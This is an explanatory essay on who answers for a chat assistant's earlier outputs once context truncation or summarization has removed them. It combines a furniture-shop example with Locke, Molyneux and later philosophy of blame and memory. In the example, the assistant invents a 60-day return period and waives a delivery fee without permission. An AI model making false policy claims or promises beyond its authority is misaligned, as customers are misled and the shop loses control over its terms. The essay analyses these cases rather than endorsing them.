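# Accountability for earlier outputs an AI conversation can no longer remember

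## What does an AI conversation lose when its opening turns are cut or summarized?

A long conversation with an AI assistant can exceed the amount of text the underlying model can take in. The software around the model then drops the oldest part of the conversation or replaces it with a summary, and the assistant keeps replying without the words it wrote at the start. Those words may have included a promise, a false statement or a wrong sum, and the user may have acted on them. Accountability for such outputs depends partly on whether they still belong to the shortened conversation, and partly on who answers for them. That might be the model, the company that made it (the developer), the company that offered it to users (the deployer), or nobody.

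Philosophers and courts have long dealt with people who cannot remember what they did. The AI case is odd in that a complete record of what the assistant wrote usually exists, often on the user's screen, but the model producing the next reply has no access to it.

### How a chat works

A language model continues text one token (roughly a short word or part of one) at a time, and it carries nothing over from one reply to the next. Each time a customer sends a message, the deployer's software adds it to a list of all the earlier messages, puts the deployer's standing instructions at the top, and sends the whole list to the model. The software then shows the model's reply to the customer and adds it to the list. The model receives its turn 6 reply at turn 7 only because the software includes it in that list.

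Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers using its Claude models, describes the service as "stateless" and tells them to send the full history every time. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, describes its own requests in the same way. Both companies also offer to store the history on their servers, so that developers only have to send the new message. Even then, the model processes the earlier text again at every turn, and OpenAI bills for it as input each time.

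The list is also the model's only record of the conversation. Anthropic points out that earlier assistant messages need not have come from Claude, since a developer can write them by hand. An assistant therefore "remembers" an earlier statement only in the sense that the software sends it the text of that statement or something derived from it.

The software can send only a limited amount of text, because a model's context window holds a fixed number of tokens. The window is the text the model can take in when it writes its next reply. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a "working memory", as distinct from the large body of text the company trained the model on. Everything counts toward the limit, including the standing instructions, any documents and the reply itself. If the input alone exceeds the limit, the service returns an error instead of a reply.

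### A furniture shop's assistant

Suppose a customer is using the assistant on a furniture shop's website to choose a sofa, an armchair and a small table. Each turn is one message from her and the assistant's reply.

- At turn 2 the assistant tells her that returns are free for 60 days. The shop's policy gives 30.
- At turn 4 it promises to waive the $40 delivery fee.
- At turn 6 it adds up her items, at $900, $340 and $180, and gives a total of $1,240. The right total is $1,420, so the reply is short by exactly the price of the table.

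The model has a window of 8,000 tokens and each turn takes 200, so 40 turns fit, ignoring the space needed for the standing instructions. If the software drops the oldest turn whenever a new one would not fit, the statement about returns disappears when turn 42 arrives, the promise when turn 44 arrives, and the wrong total when turn 46 arrives. After turn 50, the window holds turns 11 to 50. At turn 51, the customer writes that she would like to order on the terms they agreed.

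In one version of the example, the software has cut the first ten turns and the model receives no trace of them. In the other, the software has replaced them with the summary "discussed returns, delivery and price".

Real windows are far larger. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic lists hold a million tokens, or 5,000 turns at 200 tokens a turn, which is far more than a sofa purchase needs. The small window is still fairly realistic, because deployers have reasons to shorten a conversation long before they must. Long documents and database search results fill a window much faster than chat does. Accuracy and recall also fall as the text grows, an effect Anthropic calls "context rot", and every token costs money each time the software sends it.

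### How the software shortens a conversation

Truncation, the simplest method, drops the oldest turns so that the rest fit. A post in the developer-forum thread *Conversations API* quotes OpenAI's reference for its truncation setting. Under "auto", the service drops items from the beginning of the conversation, and under "disabled", the default, a request that is too long fails with an error. That default matters for responsibility because, if a deployer's assistant loses turn 2 through this setting, someone chose to let the conversation continue without it rather than fail visibly.

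Developers can also write their own rule for trimming a conversation. OpenAI's *Context Engineering* (2025), a worked example since archived by the company, shows a rule that keeps only the last few user messages and whatever followed each of them. In the demonstration, a customer reports a blinking red light on a laptop, says it is a MacBook Pro that is overheating, and then works through a firmware check, a factory reset and two error codes. With the rule set to keep three turns, the text the model would receive at the end includes the error codes but not the red light or the make of the laptop. OpenAI lists as one drawback of this method that the assistant can appear to "forget" promises partway through a long session.

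A sliding window truncates a conversation automatically as it grows. Google's *Manage sessions for the Live API*, which covers the company's service for live voice and text, describes two settings. The trigger is the length at which shortening starts, and the target is the length to which the software cuts the history. By default the trigger is 80% of a 128,000-token window and the target is half of the trigger, so the history shrinks from about 102,000 tokens to about 51,000. A developer can set the trigger as low as 5,000. The sample code uses a trigger of 10,000 and a target of 2,000, which at the furniture shop's 200 tokens a turn would reduce a fifty-turn conversation to its last ten turns. The service may also summarize old turns instead of discarding them. According to Google's *SlidingWindow interface*, the remaining turns always start with a user's message, and the standing instructions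 always stay above them.

The shop's returns policy is very likely in the standing instructions, so at turn 51 the model would have "30 days" in its context and no sign that it ever wrote "60 days". If the customer mentions 60 days, everything the model can consult suggests that she is mistaken.

Truncation and the sliding window both remove the oldest text first, so the $40 promise is lost along with the greetings around it. In *The Narrative Continuity Test*, a proposal for judging whether an AI system remains the same conversational partner over time, Natangelo (2025) calls this kind of forgetting structurally indiscriminate because information leaves the window regardless of its relevance.

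Compaction is meant to improve on this by replacing earlier turns with a shorter summary, usually written by a model. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) describes how this usually works in AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with software tools. When the conversation reaches some fraction of the window, commonly 90 to 95%, the software prompts the model to summarize the work so far, then discards the old text and continues from the summary. In the shop's window, that would happen at around turn 36. According to Anthropic's *Compaction overview*, the deployer can also keep the most recent turns word for word, and can replace the default summary instructions with its own. Anthropic suggests custom instructions for cases where the default drops something that a later turn needs.

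What a summary keeps depends heavily on its instructions. The sample instructions in OpenAI's guide, written for technical support, call for at most 200 words under eight headings, including the product, the reported issue, the steps tried, identifiers such as ticket numbers, and the next recommended step. A promise could fit under "Current Status & Blockers", but no heading is specifically for promises or for what the assistant has told the customer about the company's terms. This fits poorly with the guide's claim that summarizing helps an assistant "remember" its commitments.

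The same guide lists the ability to correct or omit earlier mistakes as an advantage of summaries, because it keeps a bad fact from spreading from reply to reply. This is sensible for the quality of the next reply, but the customer may have written down $1,240, and a summary that omits the wrong total also removes the text that might have prompted the assistant to tell her about it. A summary can also preserve a mistake. If "returns free for 60 days" gets into the summary as a fact, the model will keep repeating it without the surrounding conversation that might have shown where the figure came from.

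Users cannot always check which of these has happened. OpenAI's service compacts a conversation into an encrypted item that OpenAI describes as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable", so the shop could not read it to see whether the promise was still there. By contrast, Dartmouth's chat service lets users view and edit the compaction themselves, according to its help page, *Chat Compaction*.

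The remaining method is retrieval from stored notes. The software saves facts or whole conversations outside the window and puts some of them back when they seem relevant. Natangelo explains that what companies market as "memory" is mostly this. Some products combine it with compaction. On paid plans with the necessary features switched on, the Claude app summarizes earlier messages when a conversation nears the limit but keeps the full history for Claude to consult, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*. One variant that Salle and colleagues tested similarly saves the complete history to a file and includes the file's location in the summary.

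Retrieval can recover earlier turns, but something has to trigger the search. When the customer mentions "the terms we agreed", a well-designed assistant has a reason to look. If she asks only how long she has to return the sofa, the policy in the standing instructions already supplies an answer, and nothing in her question indicates that turn 2 contains a different one. Natangelo describes a similar case in which a user discloses a food allergy and the system fails to bring it up during meal planning several sessions later, although the note is still stored.

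### Where the past survives

The opening turns can persist in the model's window, on the user's screen and in the logs of the companies involved. Shortening affects the first and usually leaves the other two alone. The transcript is the full record of a conversation as kept by the user or the provider, whether or not the model still receives it. TypingMind's *Context Summary*, the documentation of a chat product for teams, states that summarizing changes only what goes to the model and that the full messages stay in the chat. By default, though, team members are not notified when this happens. A customer who gets no notice can scroll up to the promise at turn 4 and will naturally assume that the assistant can still see it too.

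Logs of a conversation may not last. OpenAI saves individual responses for 30 days by default, and a developer can turn this off, but conversations that a developer stores as such have no 30-day limit. In the furniture case, a dispute over the 60-day claim would arise between day 31 and day 60, after the default storage period has ended, so the shop would need a stored conversation or its own records. A customer who has closed the chat window may have no record of the claim.

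The past survives somewhere in the system, and this bears on whose past it is. In *Irresponsible Counselors*, an essay on people who turn to language models for personal advice, Bertina and Shakeri (2026) distinguish the model, which is stateless, from the deployed system, which has session memory and often databases and logs. They attribute the impression of a stable partner who remembers the user to this infrastructure. They also hold that responsibility for the advice ends up dispersed among designers, service providers, regulators and the user. That may be right, but "responsibility" covers several relations, and they need not all disperse in the same way.

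### Four kinds of responsibility

An act is attributable to an agent if it is properly credited to that agent as its own. The agent is answerable for the act if it can properly be asked to explain, justify or correct it. The agent is accountable, in the narrow sense, if it can properly be blamed, sanctioned or required to repair the harm. In a phrase like "accountability for earlier outputs", "accountability" has a broader sense that also covers attributability and answerability. Liability is a legal duty to compensate or perform, and it can fall on someone who did not do the act.

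At turn 51, one of these can hold without the others. The customer might paste turn 4 into the chat and ask the assistant to explain it, which treats the assistant as answerable but doesn't assume that blaming it would make sense. The shop might owe her $40 even if no person there ever saw the promise. Someone could accept both points and still doubt that the model now writing is the author of turn 4 in any sense that matters.

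The three statements also commit a speaker to different things. A commitment is something others can hold a speaker to because of what it said, such as keeping a promise, or defending or withdrawing a claim. The promise gave the shop's side something to do that it had no reason to do before turn 4. The customer wants the waiver, and an apology for forgetting it would be a poor substitute. The promise is also the hardest of the three statements to reconstruct, since no price list or policy records it. Salle and colleagues noticed something similar with coding agents, which could recover most of what compaction discarded by re-reading their files, but not rules that existed only in the conversation.

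In the returns example, the model can easily recover the correct return period but miss that it had committed itself to a different one. Correctly answering "30 days" at turn 51 does not withdraw the earlier answer of 60 days, so the customer needs to hear that the earlier figure was false. If she bought the sofa because of that figure, a correction may not be enough, which raises the question of whether someone should honor the longer period or compensate her for her loss.

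The wrong total looks like the mildest case. Anyone who still has the three prices can redo the sum, and few people would think an addition error entitles the customer to a free table. Usually it is enough to give the right figure and say that the old one was wrong. But the prices may have been lost with the opening turns, leaving the model nothing to add up. The customer may also have relied on the total, much as she might have relied on the 60 days. If she turned down a $1,300 offer elsewhere because $1,240 was lower, correcting the total does not bring that offer back.

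## Why did Locke tie accountability to consciousness, and what did he say of the drunkard and the sleepwalker?

The English philosopher John Locke gave the best-known argument that someone who has lost all consciousness of an act no longer owns it. If something like his view applies to a chat, an assistant that can no longer see its promise about the delivery fee may not be the party that made it. Locke made this argument in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to the second edition of his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694. His friend William Molyneux, an Irish philosopher, had encouraged him to write on the subject and later questioned one of the chapter's examples.

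### The man and the person

Locke thought that we must say what kind of thing something is before we can say whether it is still the same thing. A mass of matter becomes a different mass when it gains or loses a single particle. An oak's matter changes as it grows from a sapling into a great tree, but it remains the same oak because it has one continuous life. Boeker, in *Locke on Relations, Identity, Persons, and Personal Identity*, calls this a "kind-dependent" approach to identity.

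Locke distinguishes a man from a person. A man, by which he means a human being, is a living body of a certain shape, and he stays the same man as long as the same life continues in that body. A person is "a thinking intelligent being, that has reason and reflection", and can think of itself as the same thing at different times and places. Locke retells a traveller's story about an old parrot in Brazil that gave sensible answers to a prince's questions. He says people would call such a creature a rational parrot rather than a man, but nothing in his definition of a person excludes it.

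Locke holds that sameness of consciousness makes someone the same person over time. A person's identity reaches back "as far as this consciousness can be extended backwards to any past action". He supports this with imaginary cases. If a prince's soul entered a cobbler's body and brought with it the consciousness of the prince's past life, the result would be the same person as the prince, accountable only for what the prince had done, though everyone else would take him for the cobbler. If two consciousnesses with no access to each other used one body, one by day and the other by night, there would be two persons in one man. Having the same soul makes no difference either, so someone with Socrates' soul but no consciousness of anything Socrates did would not be the same person as Socrates.

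Ordinary forgetting does not divide a person in this way. Locke points out that nobody remembers his whole past at once, and that people sometimes recover a memory after twenty years. The difficult case is a part of life that someone has lost "beyond a possibility of retrieving". Locke considers the objection that I am still the one who did those things, and answers that "I" here refers only to the man. He supports this with the law, which did not punish the sober man for what the madman did, and with the English habit of saying that someone is "not himself".

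### Why punishment follows consciousness

Locke tied accountability to consciousness largely for moral reasons. He called "person" a forensic term, meaning that we use it to assign actions and their merit, as a court does. It applies only to a being that can understand a law and can be happy or miserable.

Locke understood reward and punishment as pleasure and pain given for something the recipient did. He asks how punishing a man for an act in another life, of which he could never be made conscious, would differ from creating him miserable. For the man there is no difference, because he cannot connect the pain with anything he recognizes as his own. Similarly, Locke says that if the waking Socrates was never conscious of what the sleeping Socrates thought, punishing him for it would be like punishing one twin for what the other did merely because they look alike. Boeker reads Locke as requiring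 that a person be in a position to understand why the punishment is just.

Locke's argument works better for punishment than for the other things people want from someone who has wronged them. A man who can never recall breaking a window may be unable to see a penalty as deserved, but his neighbor still needs a new window. Locke makes attributability a condition of accountability in the narrow sense. He does not discuss who should pay a debt or correct a false statement, so the customer could accept his whole argument and still want her $40 back.

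Owning an act is not enough for punishment either. Boeker distinguishes identity (whether this is the person who did it) from desert. The act must also have been free, and it must merit reward or punishment, which Locke judged by comparing actions with divine law, civil law and the law of opinion or reputation. Even if the furniture shop's assistant at turn 51 still owned the wrong total from turn 6, it would not follow that it deserved anything for it.

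### The drunkard and the sleepwalker

Locke saw that court practice seemed to count against his view. Courts punished people for what they did when drunk, even if they were never conscious of it afterwards, and he says sleepwalkers were treated the same way. In section 22 of the chapter, he replies roughly as follows.

1. Punishment belongs to persons, and a person extends only as far as consciousness does.
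2. The drunkard may truly have no consciousness of what he did.
3. Others can prove the act against him, but nobody can prove the lack of consciousness for him, because a court cannot tell for certain whether it is real or feigned.
4. A court has to judge by what it can know, so it justly refuses the plea and punishes him.
5. At the Last Judgment the secrets of all hearts will be open, and "no one shall be made to answer for what he knows nothing of".

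This justifies the court's sentence but doesn't show that the drunkard deserves it. Boeker imagines a woman who walks home drunk, bumps into a neighbor and breaks his leg, and remembers none of it the next morning. A human court may punish her, but on Boeker's reading Locke thought it ultimately unjust to hold her accountable. Locke is slightly more cautious, saying only that "it may be reasonable to think" God will judge this way.

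The passage also combines two failures of consciousness. The drunkard may have known what he was doing and forgotten it later, whereas the sleepwalker may never have known. For this reason, Loque (2022) argues in *John Locke e a Identidade Pessoal* that the sleepwalker belongs with the madman, not the drunkard. Boeker takes Locke to require consciousness both when the person acts and when others call him to account. The shop's assistant wrote its promise at turn 4 with the whole conversation in the model's context window, so the nearest human comparison is probably a person who was sober at the time and forgot afterwards.

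### Molyneux's objection

Molyneux had praised the chapter when Locke sent it to him in manuscript. When he reread it, he decided the answer about the drunkard was incomplete and wrote to Locke on December 23, 1693. Their exchange appears in the 1823 *Works of Locke*.

Molyneux argued that drunkenness is itself a crime, and that one crime cannot excuse another. He compared the drunkard to a man who shoots at a deer to steal it and accidentally kills someone. An accidental killing was not normally a capital offense, but this one was, because the man was already breaking the law. Molyneux considered sleepwalking, by contrast, an illness that the patient cannot prevent. He said that as a juror he could acquit a sleepwalker who had killed someone, and that it would be easy to tell from the circumstances how far the man was pretending. Modern courts also tend to excuse sleepwalkers more readily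 than drunks.

Locke replied on January 19, 1694 that he could not use this argument, however good it was, because it had nothing to do with consciousness. If a court may punish a man for a drunken crime that everyone accepts he is not conscious of, Locke wrote, "it overturns my hypothesis". The example of the deer thief did not help, since nobody doubted that the thief was conscious. Locke then offered his own case, in which a man drinks too much, gets a fever from it, and commits a crime during an hour of delirium. He asked how, if punishing this man would be unjust, it could be just to punish a man for what he does in a drunken frenzy without a fever, since drink caused both the delirium and the frenzy.

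I doubt that this would move anyone who already agreed with Molyneux.

Someone who blames the drunkard for choosing to drink can blame the man in both cases, or can say that drinking foreseeably leads to a frenzy but not to a fever.

Molyneux wrote on February 17 that Locke had satisfied him, but then asked why nobody can prove lack of consciousness for a drunkard when they can for a man in a frenzy, since a man could fake either. Molyneux thought the law must treat the two differently because people usually choose to get drunk but do not choose to go mad.

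On May 26 Locke conceded that, since drunkenness is voluntary, "want of consciousness ought not to be presumed in favour of the drunkard", whereas a real frenzy is a misfortune and a just excuse. This narrow concession concerns what a court should assume when it does not know whether the drunkard is conscious of his act. Locke did not say that a court may justly punish a drunkard whom it knows to be unconscious of his act, which would have overturned his hypothesis. He changed the book just as little. According to Loque, he used the second edition's list of errata to add a sentence to section 22, which explains that the act is proved and the lack of consciousness cannot be, but does not mention that drinking is voluntary.

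### When the defendant remembers nothing

In his last letter, Locke says human justice must distinguish real from counterfeit unconsciousness, but in section 22 he says it cannot do so with certainty. Loque thinks Locke never resolved this difficulty. If a defendant truly does not recognize the crime as his own, the punishment is unjust from his point of view. The judge has no access to the defendant's mind, and so cannot establish whether he is the person who committed the crime or whether punishing him would be just. Locke supports conviction, although his view that just punishment rests on personal identity would lead one to expect acquittal.

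Loque makes two objections to this. First, Locke demands a proof that no defendant could supply, because nobody else can inspect his consciousness. Second, the proof against the defendant shows only that this man committed the crime. To conclude that this person did, the judge has to infer sameness of person from sameness of man, although Locke insists in the chapter that one can hold without the other. Other scholars had already made the second objection, and Loque adds the first.

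Defenders of Locke have suggested that a verdict can rest on probability, or that God will compensate anyone whom a court punishes unjustly. Loque replies that neither idea is in Locke's chapter, but the appeal to probability still seems a reasonable extension of it. The same man is nearly always the same person, and guilty defendants have an obvious motive to claim they remember nothing, so a court that refused the plea might make fewer mistakes than one that accepted it. This argument holds only while the evidence about the defendant's mind is poor. If Molyneux was right that circumstances can reveal pretence, the court ought to examine them before it refuses the plea.

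### What logs would change

Locke says that without consciousness a substance is no more a person than a carcass is. His account doesn't settle whether a language model is conscious, so applying it to a chat means borrowing only its form, with the text available to the model replacing the acts a person is conscious of.

On those terms, the assistant's claim at turn 51 is that turn 4 is not available to it. A deployer that logs everything its software sends can check this. The claim is true if the input left out turns 1 to 10 and the assistant had no way to search for them, and false if turn 4 was in the input. Locke justified punishing the drunkard on the ground that a court cannot tell a real lapse from a feigned one. A deployer with these logs often can, and in those cases his reason does not apply.

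The problem remains in some other cases. A log records which text the model had, but not how much the model used it. If turn 4 was in the middle of a very long input and the assistant overlooked it, no one could tell why from the log alone. Encrypted summaries like OpenAI's are also a problem, because the log would show only that the model received one.

Locke's drunkard had no way to prove that he was not conscious of what he had done. In the furniture shop case, the customer may be able to prove the promise with a screenshot, but the shop holds the log that would show whether the model still had access to the promise. If the shop wants to rely on the assistant's lack of access and does not produce the log, a court could reasonably presume against the shop, much as Locke agreed to presume against the drunkard.

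When the log does prove the memory loss, Locke's principle favors excusing the assistant, as God would excuse the drunkard. Molyneux's point about voluntary drinking then applies to the shop or one of its suppliers, because that company, not the assistant, chose the size of the context window and the rule for shortening the conversation.

### What Locke meant by consciousness

So far this report has treated "available to the model" as meaning "conscious of", without looking closely at what Locke meant by consciousness. His interpreters disagree about what he meant, and their readings lead to different conclusions about accountability for the chat's earlier outputs.

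Many readers have taken Locke to mean memory by "consciousness". On this reading, a person today is the same as an earlier person if he can remember at least some of that earlier person's experiences. The eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid objected that a general might remember his exploits as a young officer but have forgotten a flogging at school that the officer still remembered. The general would then be both the same person as the boy and not the same.

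Boeker (2016), in *The Role of Appropriation in Locke's Account of Persons and Personal Identity*, explains that Kenneth Winkler, a historian of philosophy, thinks Locke could accept a chain of overlapping memories instead. But this repair causes trouble for section 22. If the drunkard at midnight and the sober man the next day both remember the same afternoon, each is the same person as the man of that afternoon. They are therefore the same person as each other, and the drunkard's crime also belongs to the sober man, who cannot remember it.

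The furniture case depends on whether accountability requires direct memory or only a chain of memories. If the promise itself has to be in the window, the conversation stopped being accountable for it when turn 44 arrived. If a chain is enough, the conversation is still accountable at turn 51, because the window then contains turn 11, which the model wrote while turn 4 was still in the window. If direct memory is required, the customer could restore accountability by pasting the promise back in. A person may learn from a diary that he did something and still not remember doing it. Pasting would restore more than that for the model, because even at turn 5 it had turn 4 only as text.

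The context window can contain an assistant message that the model never wrote, since a developer can write one by hand. Locke worried about a similar possibility, that a mind might have represented to it "as done by itself, what it never did", and he trusted God's goodness to prevent it. Boeker points out that memory in Locke's sense requires the mind to have actually had the earlier perception. For a chat, someone could check a reliable log to see whether the model wrote the message.

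Boeker thinks that Locke means more by consciousness than memory. Locke writes of being conscious of present thoughts and of consciousness extending into the future, and memory covers only the past. Boeker emphasizes that consciousness unites experiences in one self and orders them in time.

Other interpreters emphasize appropriation, or taking an act as one's own. Locke writes in section 26 that a person "owns and imputes to itself past actions", and Winkler argues that what a self includes depends on what it appropriates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* raises the worry that a criminal could then escape responsibility by disowning the crime. Winkler answers that people do not appropriate or disown acts at will, but accept what their consciousness reveals to them.

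Antonia LoLordo, another Locke scholar, treats appropriation as what makes someone the same person over time. Boeker disagrees, partly because Locke said that identity consists in consciousness when he could easily have said appropriation. Boeker compares appropriation with Locke's theory of property, in which people make fruit or land their own by mixing their labor with it. She holds that appropriation is a precondition for moral accountability, but that consciousness is still the relation that makes a person the same over time.

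If the customer at the shop pasted in turn 4, the model might reply, "Yes, I promised to waive the fee." This sounds like appropriation, but the model might say the same about a promise she had invented, because it no longer has the original turn to compare with what she pasted. A denial would be equally weak evidence that it had never made a promise. Winkler's reply to the worry about criminals relies on a consciousness that reveals the act to the person who did it, whereas in the shortened chat the model learns of the promise only from the customer's message.

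Galen Strawson (2011), in *Locke on Personal Identity*, gives concern a larger role. He argues that being conscious of an act, in Locke's special sense, means experiencing it as one's own, and that people necessarily care about whatever is their own. Locke had already connected consciousness with concern in an earlier chapter of *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding*, where he says that the waking Socrates has no more concern for the happiness of his sleeping soul than for that of a stranger in the Indies. The connection mattered especially to a Christian who expected God to reward or punish him in an afterlife, since nothing could concern him more than which acts he would have to answer for.

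This helps with a case that the memory reading explains poorly. A person may know that he did something, no longer remember doing it "from the inside", and still feel responsible. Strawson (2015), in *'The Secrets of All Hearts'*, suggests that this feeling may show that the person is still concerned in the act, and therefore conscious of it in the way Locke requires.

*Locke on Personal Identity*, a review of Strawson's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, raises two objections to his interpretation. Strawson holds that the acts a person is accountable for all come from the life of a single human being. The reviewer argues that this does not fit Locke's prince, who keeps his own past in the cobbler's body. The reviewer also thinks Strawson separates consciousness from memory too sharply, since Locke's discussion of forgetting in section 20 is explicitly about lost memory.

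If a better summary had told the shop's assistant that it had promised to waive the fee, the assistant would have a record of the promise but not the original exchange, much like a person who knows what he did but cannot remember doing it. On Strawson's account, that person still owns the act because it still matters to him. If nothing can matter to the model, the promise was never its own in this sense, even at turn 5, before the opening turns were cut.

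## Can someone be blamed for what they cannot remember?

Locke's question has become a practical one in prisons that hold people with dementia. Dufner (2012), in *Should the Late Stage Demented be Punished for Past Crimes?*, describes a New York prison unit for such inmates, where officials said that some could not remember their crimes. She argues that people in the late stages of dementia do not belong in prison, and that memory of the crime matters in these cases.

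### The case for requiring memory

Dufner builds on the legal philosopher Antony Duff's view that punishment is a message the state sends to the offender in the hope that he will respond.

1. Punishment is justified only if the offender is capable of understanding and responding to the condemnation it conveys.
2. To respond as an offender should, he must be able to appreciate from the inside that he is the one who committed the crime.
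3. Someone who has permanently lost all memory of the crime can only regret that it happened, as a stranger might.
4. So punishing him is not justified.

The same reasoning would apply to much ordinary blame, since people who blame someone usually want that person to acknowledge the act. Dufner defends the first premise by arguing that if punishment only had to express society's disapproval, the state would have no reason to stop when the prisoner died. It could go on punishing him by burying him in a special prison graveyard.

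The third premise is harder to accept. Imagine a man who watches a recording of himself hitting a friend on a night he cannot recall. He can be ashamed of it in a way that no bystander could, and he has reason to wonder whether he will do it again. To respond, he needs to understand that he did it, and evidence can give him that understanding. The Brains Blog's *In Prison, Without Knowing Why* defends releasing or civilly committing offenders with late dementia on the narrower ground that they lack a basic understanding of the connection between the punishment and the crime. Dufner accepts that late dementia usually destroys comprehension and memory together, so her practical conclusion hardly depends on the memory requirement.

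She also limits that requirement to memory loss that is involuntary, clinically provable and not a means of escaping punishment. For a chat, a deployer's logs could supply the proof. It is less clear whether the loss was involuntary, because the shop had a say in it but the assistant didn't.

### The case against

Suppose a man humiliates his daughter at her wedding and then drinks until he forgets it. If blame required memory, the drinking would clear him. David Shoemaker's *Personal Identity and Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives drunkenness, repression and trauma as cases in which an act can remain a person's own after they forget it. Remembering an act isn't enough to make it yours, either. If a surgeon copied someone else's memory of a crime into your brain, you would seem to remember committing it, but the crime would still be theirs.

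Clarke, in *Still Guilty*, defends the stronger claim that blameworthiness never ends:

1. A person who is guilty of a moral offense remains guilty of it forever.
2. Anyone who is guilty of an offense is culpable for it, and therefore worthy of blame for it.
3. So a person who was once worthy of blame for an offense always will be.

Clarke distinguishes whether someone is worthy of blame from whether anyone should, all things considered, keep blaming them. Total amnesia might be a good reason to stop, but he thinks the person would still be worthy of blame.

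The argument depends mostly on its second premise. Matheson (2024), in *Blameworthiness Is Terminable*, replies that someone who was a good dancer in her youth may not be one now, even though it will always be true that she was. Blameworthiness might fade in the same way, even though the offense still happened. Clarke's best counterexample is that people fittingly blame the dead, such as Hitler, who no longer has any attitudes if death is annihilation. Matheson answers that they are blaming Hitler as he was.

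This disagreement is largely about whether we blame people for a past act or a present flaw, and the two sides disagree less about memory than they seem to. Matheson and Andrew Khoury, his co-author on an earlier paper on the question, do not think forgetting alone ends blameworthiness. In their view, the father at the wedding is still to blame because he wakes up with the same contempt for his daughter that he had the night before.

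### What might replace memory

In *Is Blameworthiness Forever?*, Khoury and Matheson propose that blame for a past act depends on how much of the psychology behind it remains. They borrow a distinction from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Two stages of a life are directly connected when the later one still has a memory, belief, desire or intention because the earlier one had it. Two stages are continuous when a chain of overlapping connections links them, as memories do for Reid's general. Most theories of personal identity require only continuity of some kind, and continuity can survive a complete change of character.

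Khoury and Matheson's main example is Leon, who drinks from a well that lets him live for centuries. At age 30 he is a ruthless conquistador and massacres the people of an island. By age 530 he has gradually become a moral saint, with no memory of the massacre and none of the attitudes that led to it. Khoury and Matheson hold that he is the same person but is no longer blameworthy for the massacre. They argue that to blame someone is to attribute a flaw to him, and that Leon no longer has the flaw. Clarke replies that having committed mass murder is itself a serious flaw. He also objects that, on their account, a serial rapist could escape blame for his rapes by taking a pill that turned him into a serial murderer who respected other people's wishes about sex.

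He would still be to blame for taking the pill. But that is a different offense from the rapes, so the objection remains fairly strong.

Khoury and Matheson leave open how quickly blameworthiness declines and which connections count most. Khoury had suggested in *Synchronic and diachronic responsibility* (2013) that responsibility over time rests on connectedness, with special weight on the mental states that led to the act. Shoemaker's encyclopedia entry similarly allows that an act can still belong to someone after a brain injury has changed much of her mind, if the act came from a central part of her character that survived. The entry also separates owning an act from being identical to the person who did it. If a bank robber split into two people, each with his plans and his excuses, both would seem to own the robbery, although they could not both be identical to him.

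### Unchanged weights, missing turns

A model's weights are the numbers, fixed in training, that determine how it continues a text. In the furniture shop conversation, the weights and standing instructions are the same at turn 51 as they were at turn 4. If owning an act requires only that the dispositions behind it persist, the assistant meets that condition better than almost any human could. It still has whatever tendency led it to waive a fee without permission, while a person who has forgotten a cruel act may have become kinder since.

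The shop could measure that tendency by replaying the opening turns 300 times. If 60 of the replies promised free delivery, the promise came from a standing disposition. If only one did, the promise was closer to a slip, which can happen because the software normally picks each token partly at random.

But the same weights and instructions also serve the shop's other customers. A stranger's chat this morning about a lamp has the same disposition, and nobody would say that it is responsible for the promise at turn 4. Khoury and Matheson ask for *distinctive* features, which vary from person to person, and they set aside beliefs such as two plus two equals four because nearly everyone has them. The weights aren't distinctive either, since all the shop's chats share them.

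The text of a thread, or continuing conversation, distinguishes it from other threads. After truncation, the only traces of turns 1 to 10 are in later turns. If the assistant wrote at turn 20 that the sofa would cost $900 delivered, the waiver still affects the conversation, even if the model can no longer tell where the figure came from. If no later turn mentions delivery, the connection may be lost entirely. The summary "discussed returns, delivery and price" preserves the subject of the promise but not what was promised.

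Khoury and Matheson's test therefore gives different results for the model and the thread, because the model has kept the tendency that produced the promise, while the thread may have kept nothing of it. On Clarke's view, the loss would not make either less blameworthy, if it could deserve blame in the first place.

### When forgetting is the fault

People also blame each other for forgetting itself. Someone who forgets a partner's birthday may hurt the partner simply by forgetting, and someone who forgets a baby in a hot car causes a separate and terrible harm. Yet there is a well-known argument that almost nobody is to blame for such lapses, because people rarely choose to forget:

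1. Ignorance excuses a wrong unless the person is to blame for being ignorant.
2. A person is to blame for being ignorant only if an earlier act or omission caused it, and he knew at the time that it might.
3. People rarely know this.
4. So people are rarely to blame for what they do because they forgot.

Clarke, in *Negligent Action and Unwitting Omission*, thinks this conclusion is too radical to believe. In his example, his wife calls as he leaves the office and he agrees to buy milk. He drives past the shop thinking about a paper and comes home without it. He rarely forgets such things, so he had no reason to set an alarm, and he often thinks about work in the car without any trouble. He still seems to be to blame, even though he committed no earlier fault. Clarke argues that he was free to buy the milk and that his lapse fell below a cognitive standard that applied to him, given his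 abilities and situation. Murray and Vargas, in *Vigilance and Control*, similarly treat many such lapses as failures of vigilance.

Experiments suggest that the public agrees with Clarke. *Forgetting and blame* (Stanley and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2026) reports seven experiments with 6,181 participants in all. Ordinarily, attributing a failure to forgetting increased blame, because participants thought the failure could and should have been prevented. Forgetting reduced blame when the person had tried to remember or had a cognitive impairment. *Responsibility for forgetting* (Murray, Murray and colleagues, 2019) reports that judgments of responsibility also depended on how much stress the forgetful person was under, but not on how much care the person took over the forgotten task. Both studies concern forgetful people, so they are only a rough guide to what a customer would think of a forgetful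 chatbot.

Clarke's standard depends on what the agent is able to do. If the software has cut turn 4 and the assistant cannot search for it, the assistant does not violate any standard that could apply to it by failing to recall the promise. If it has a search tool and the customer refers to "the terms we agreed", failing to search looks more like driving past the shop. The same is true if turn 4 is still in the input and the assistant overlooks it. The assistant might say in any of these cases that it has no record of a promise, so the customer cannot tell from its reply which case applies.

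### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

If the assistant could not have remembered, the natural place to look for fault is the decision that made it forget. Bernecker (2018), in *On the Blameworthiness of Forgetting*, contrasts a wrongdoer who loses his memory through no fault of his own with one who deliberately causes the loss by taking a forgetting pill before he commits the wrong. The loss may excuse the first man but not the second. Philosophers call this way of assigning blame "tracing". An agent who lacks control or awareness when he acts can still be to blame if the act results from an earlier choice that he made with both. Holly Smith called the earlier choice a "benighting act" when the agent worsens his own knowledge, or fails to improve it, and later does wrong without realizing it.

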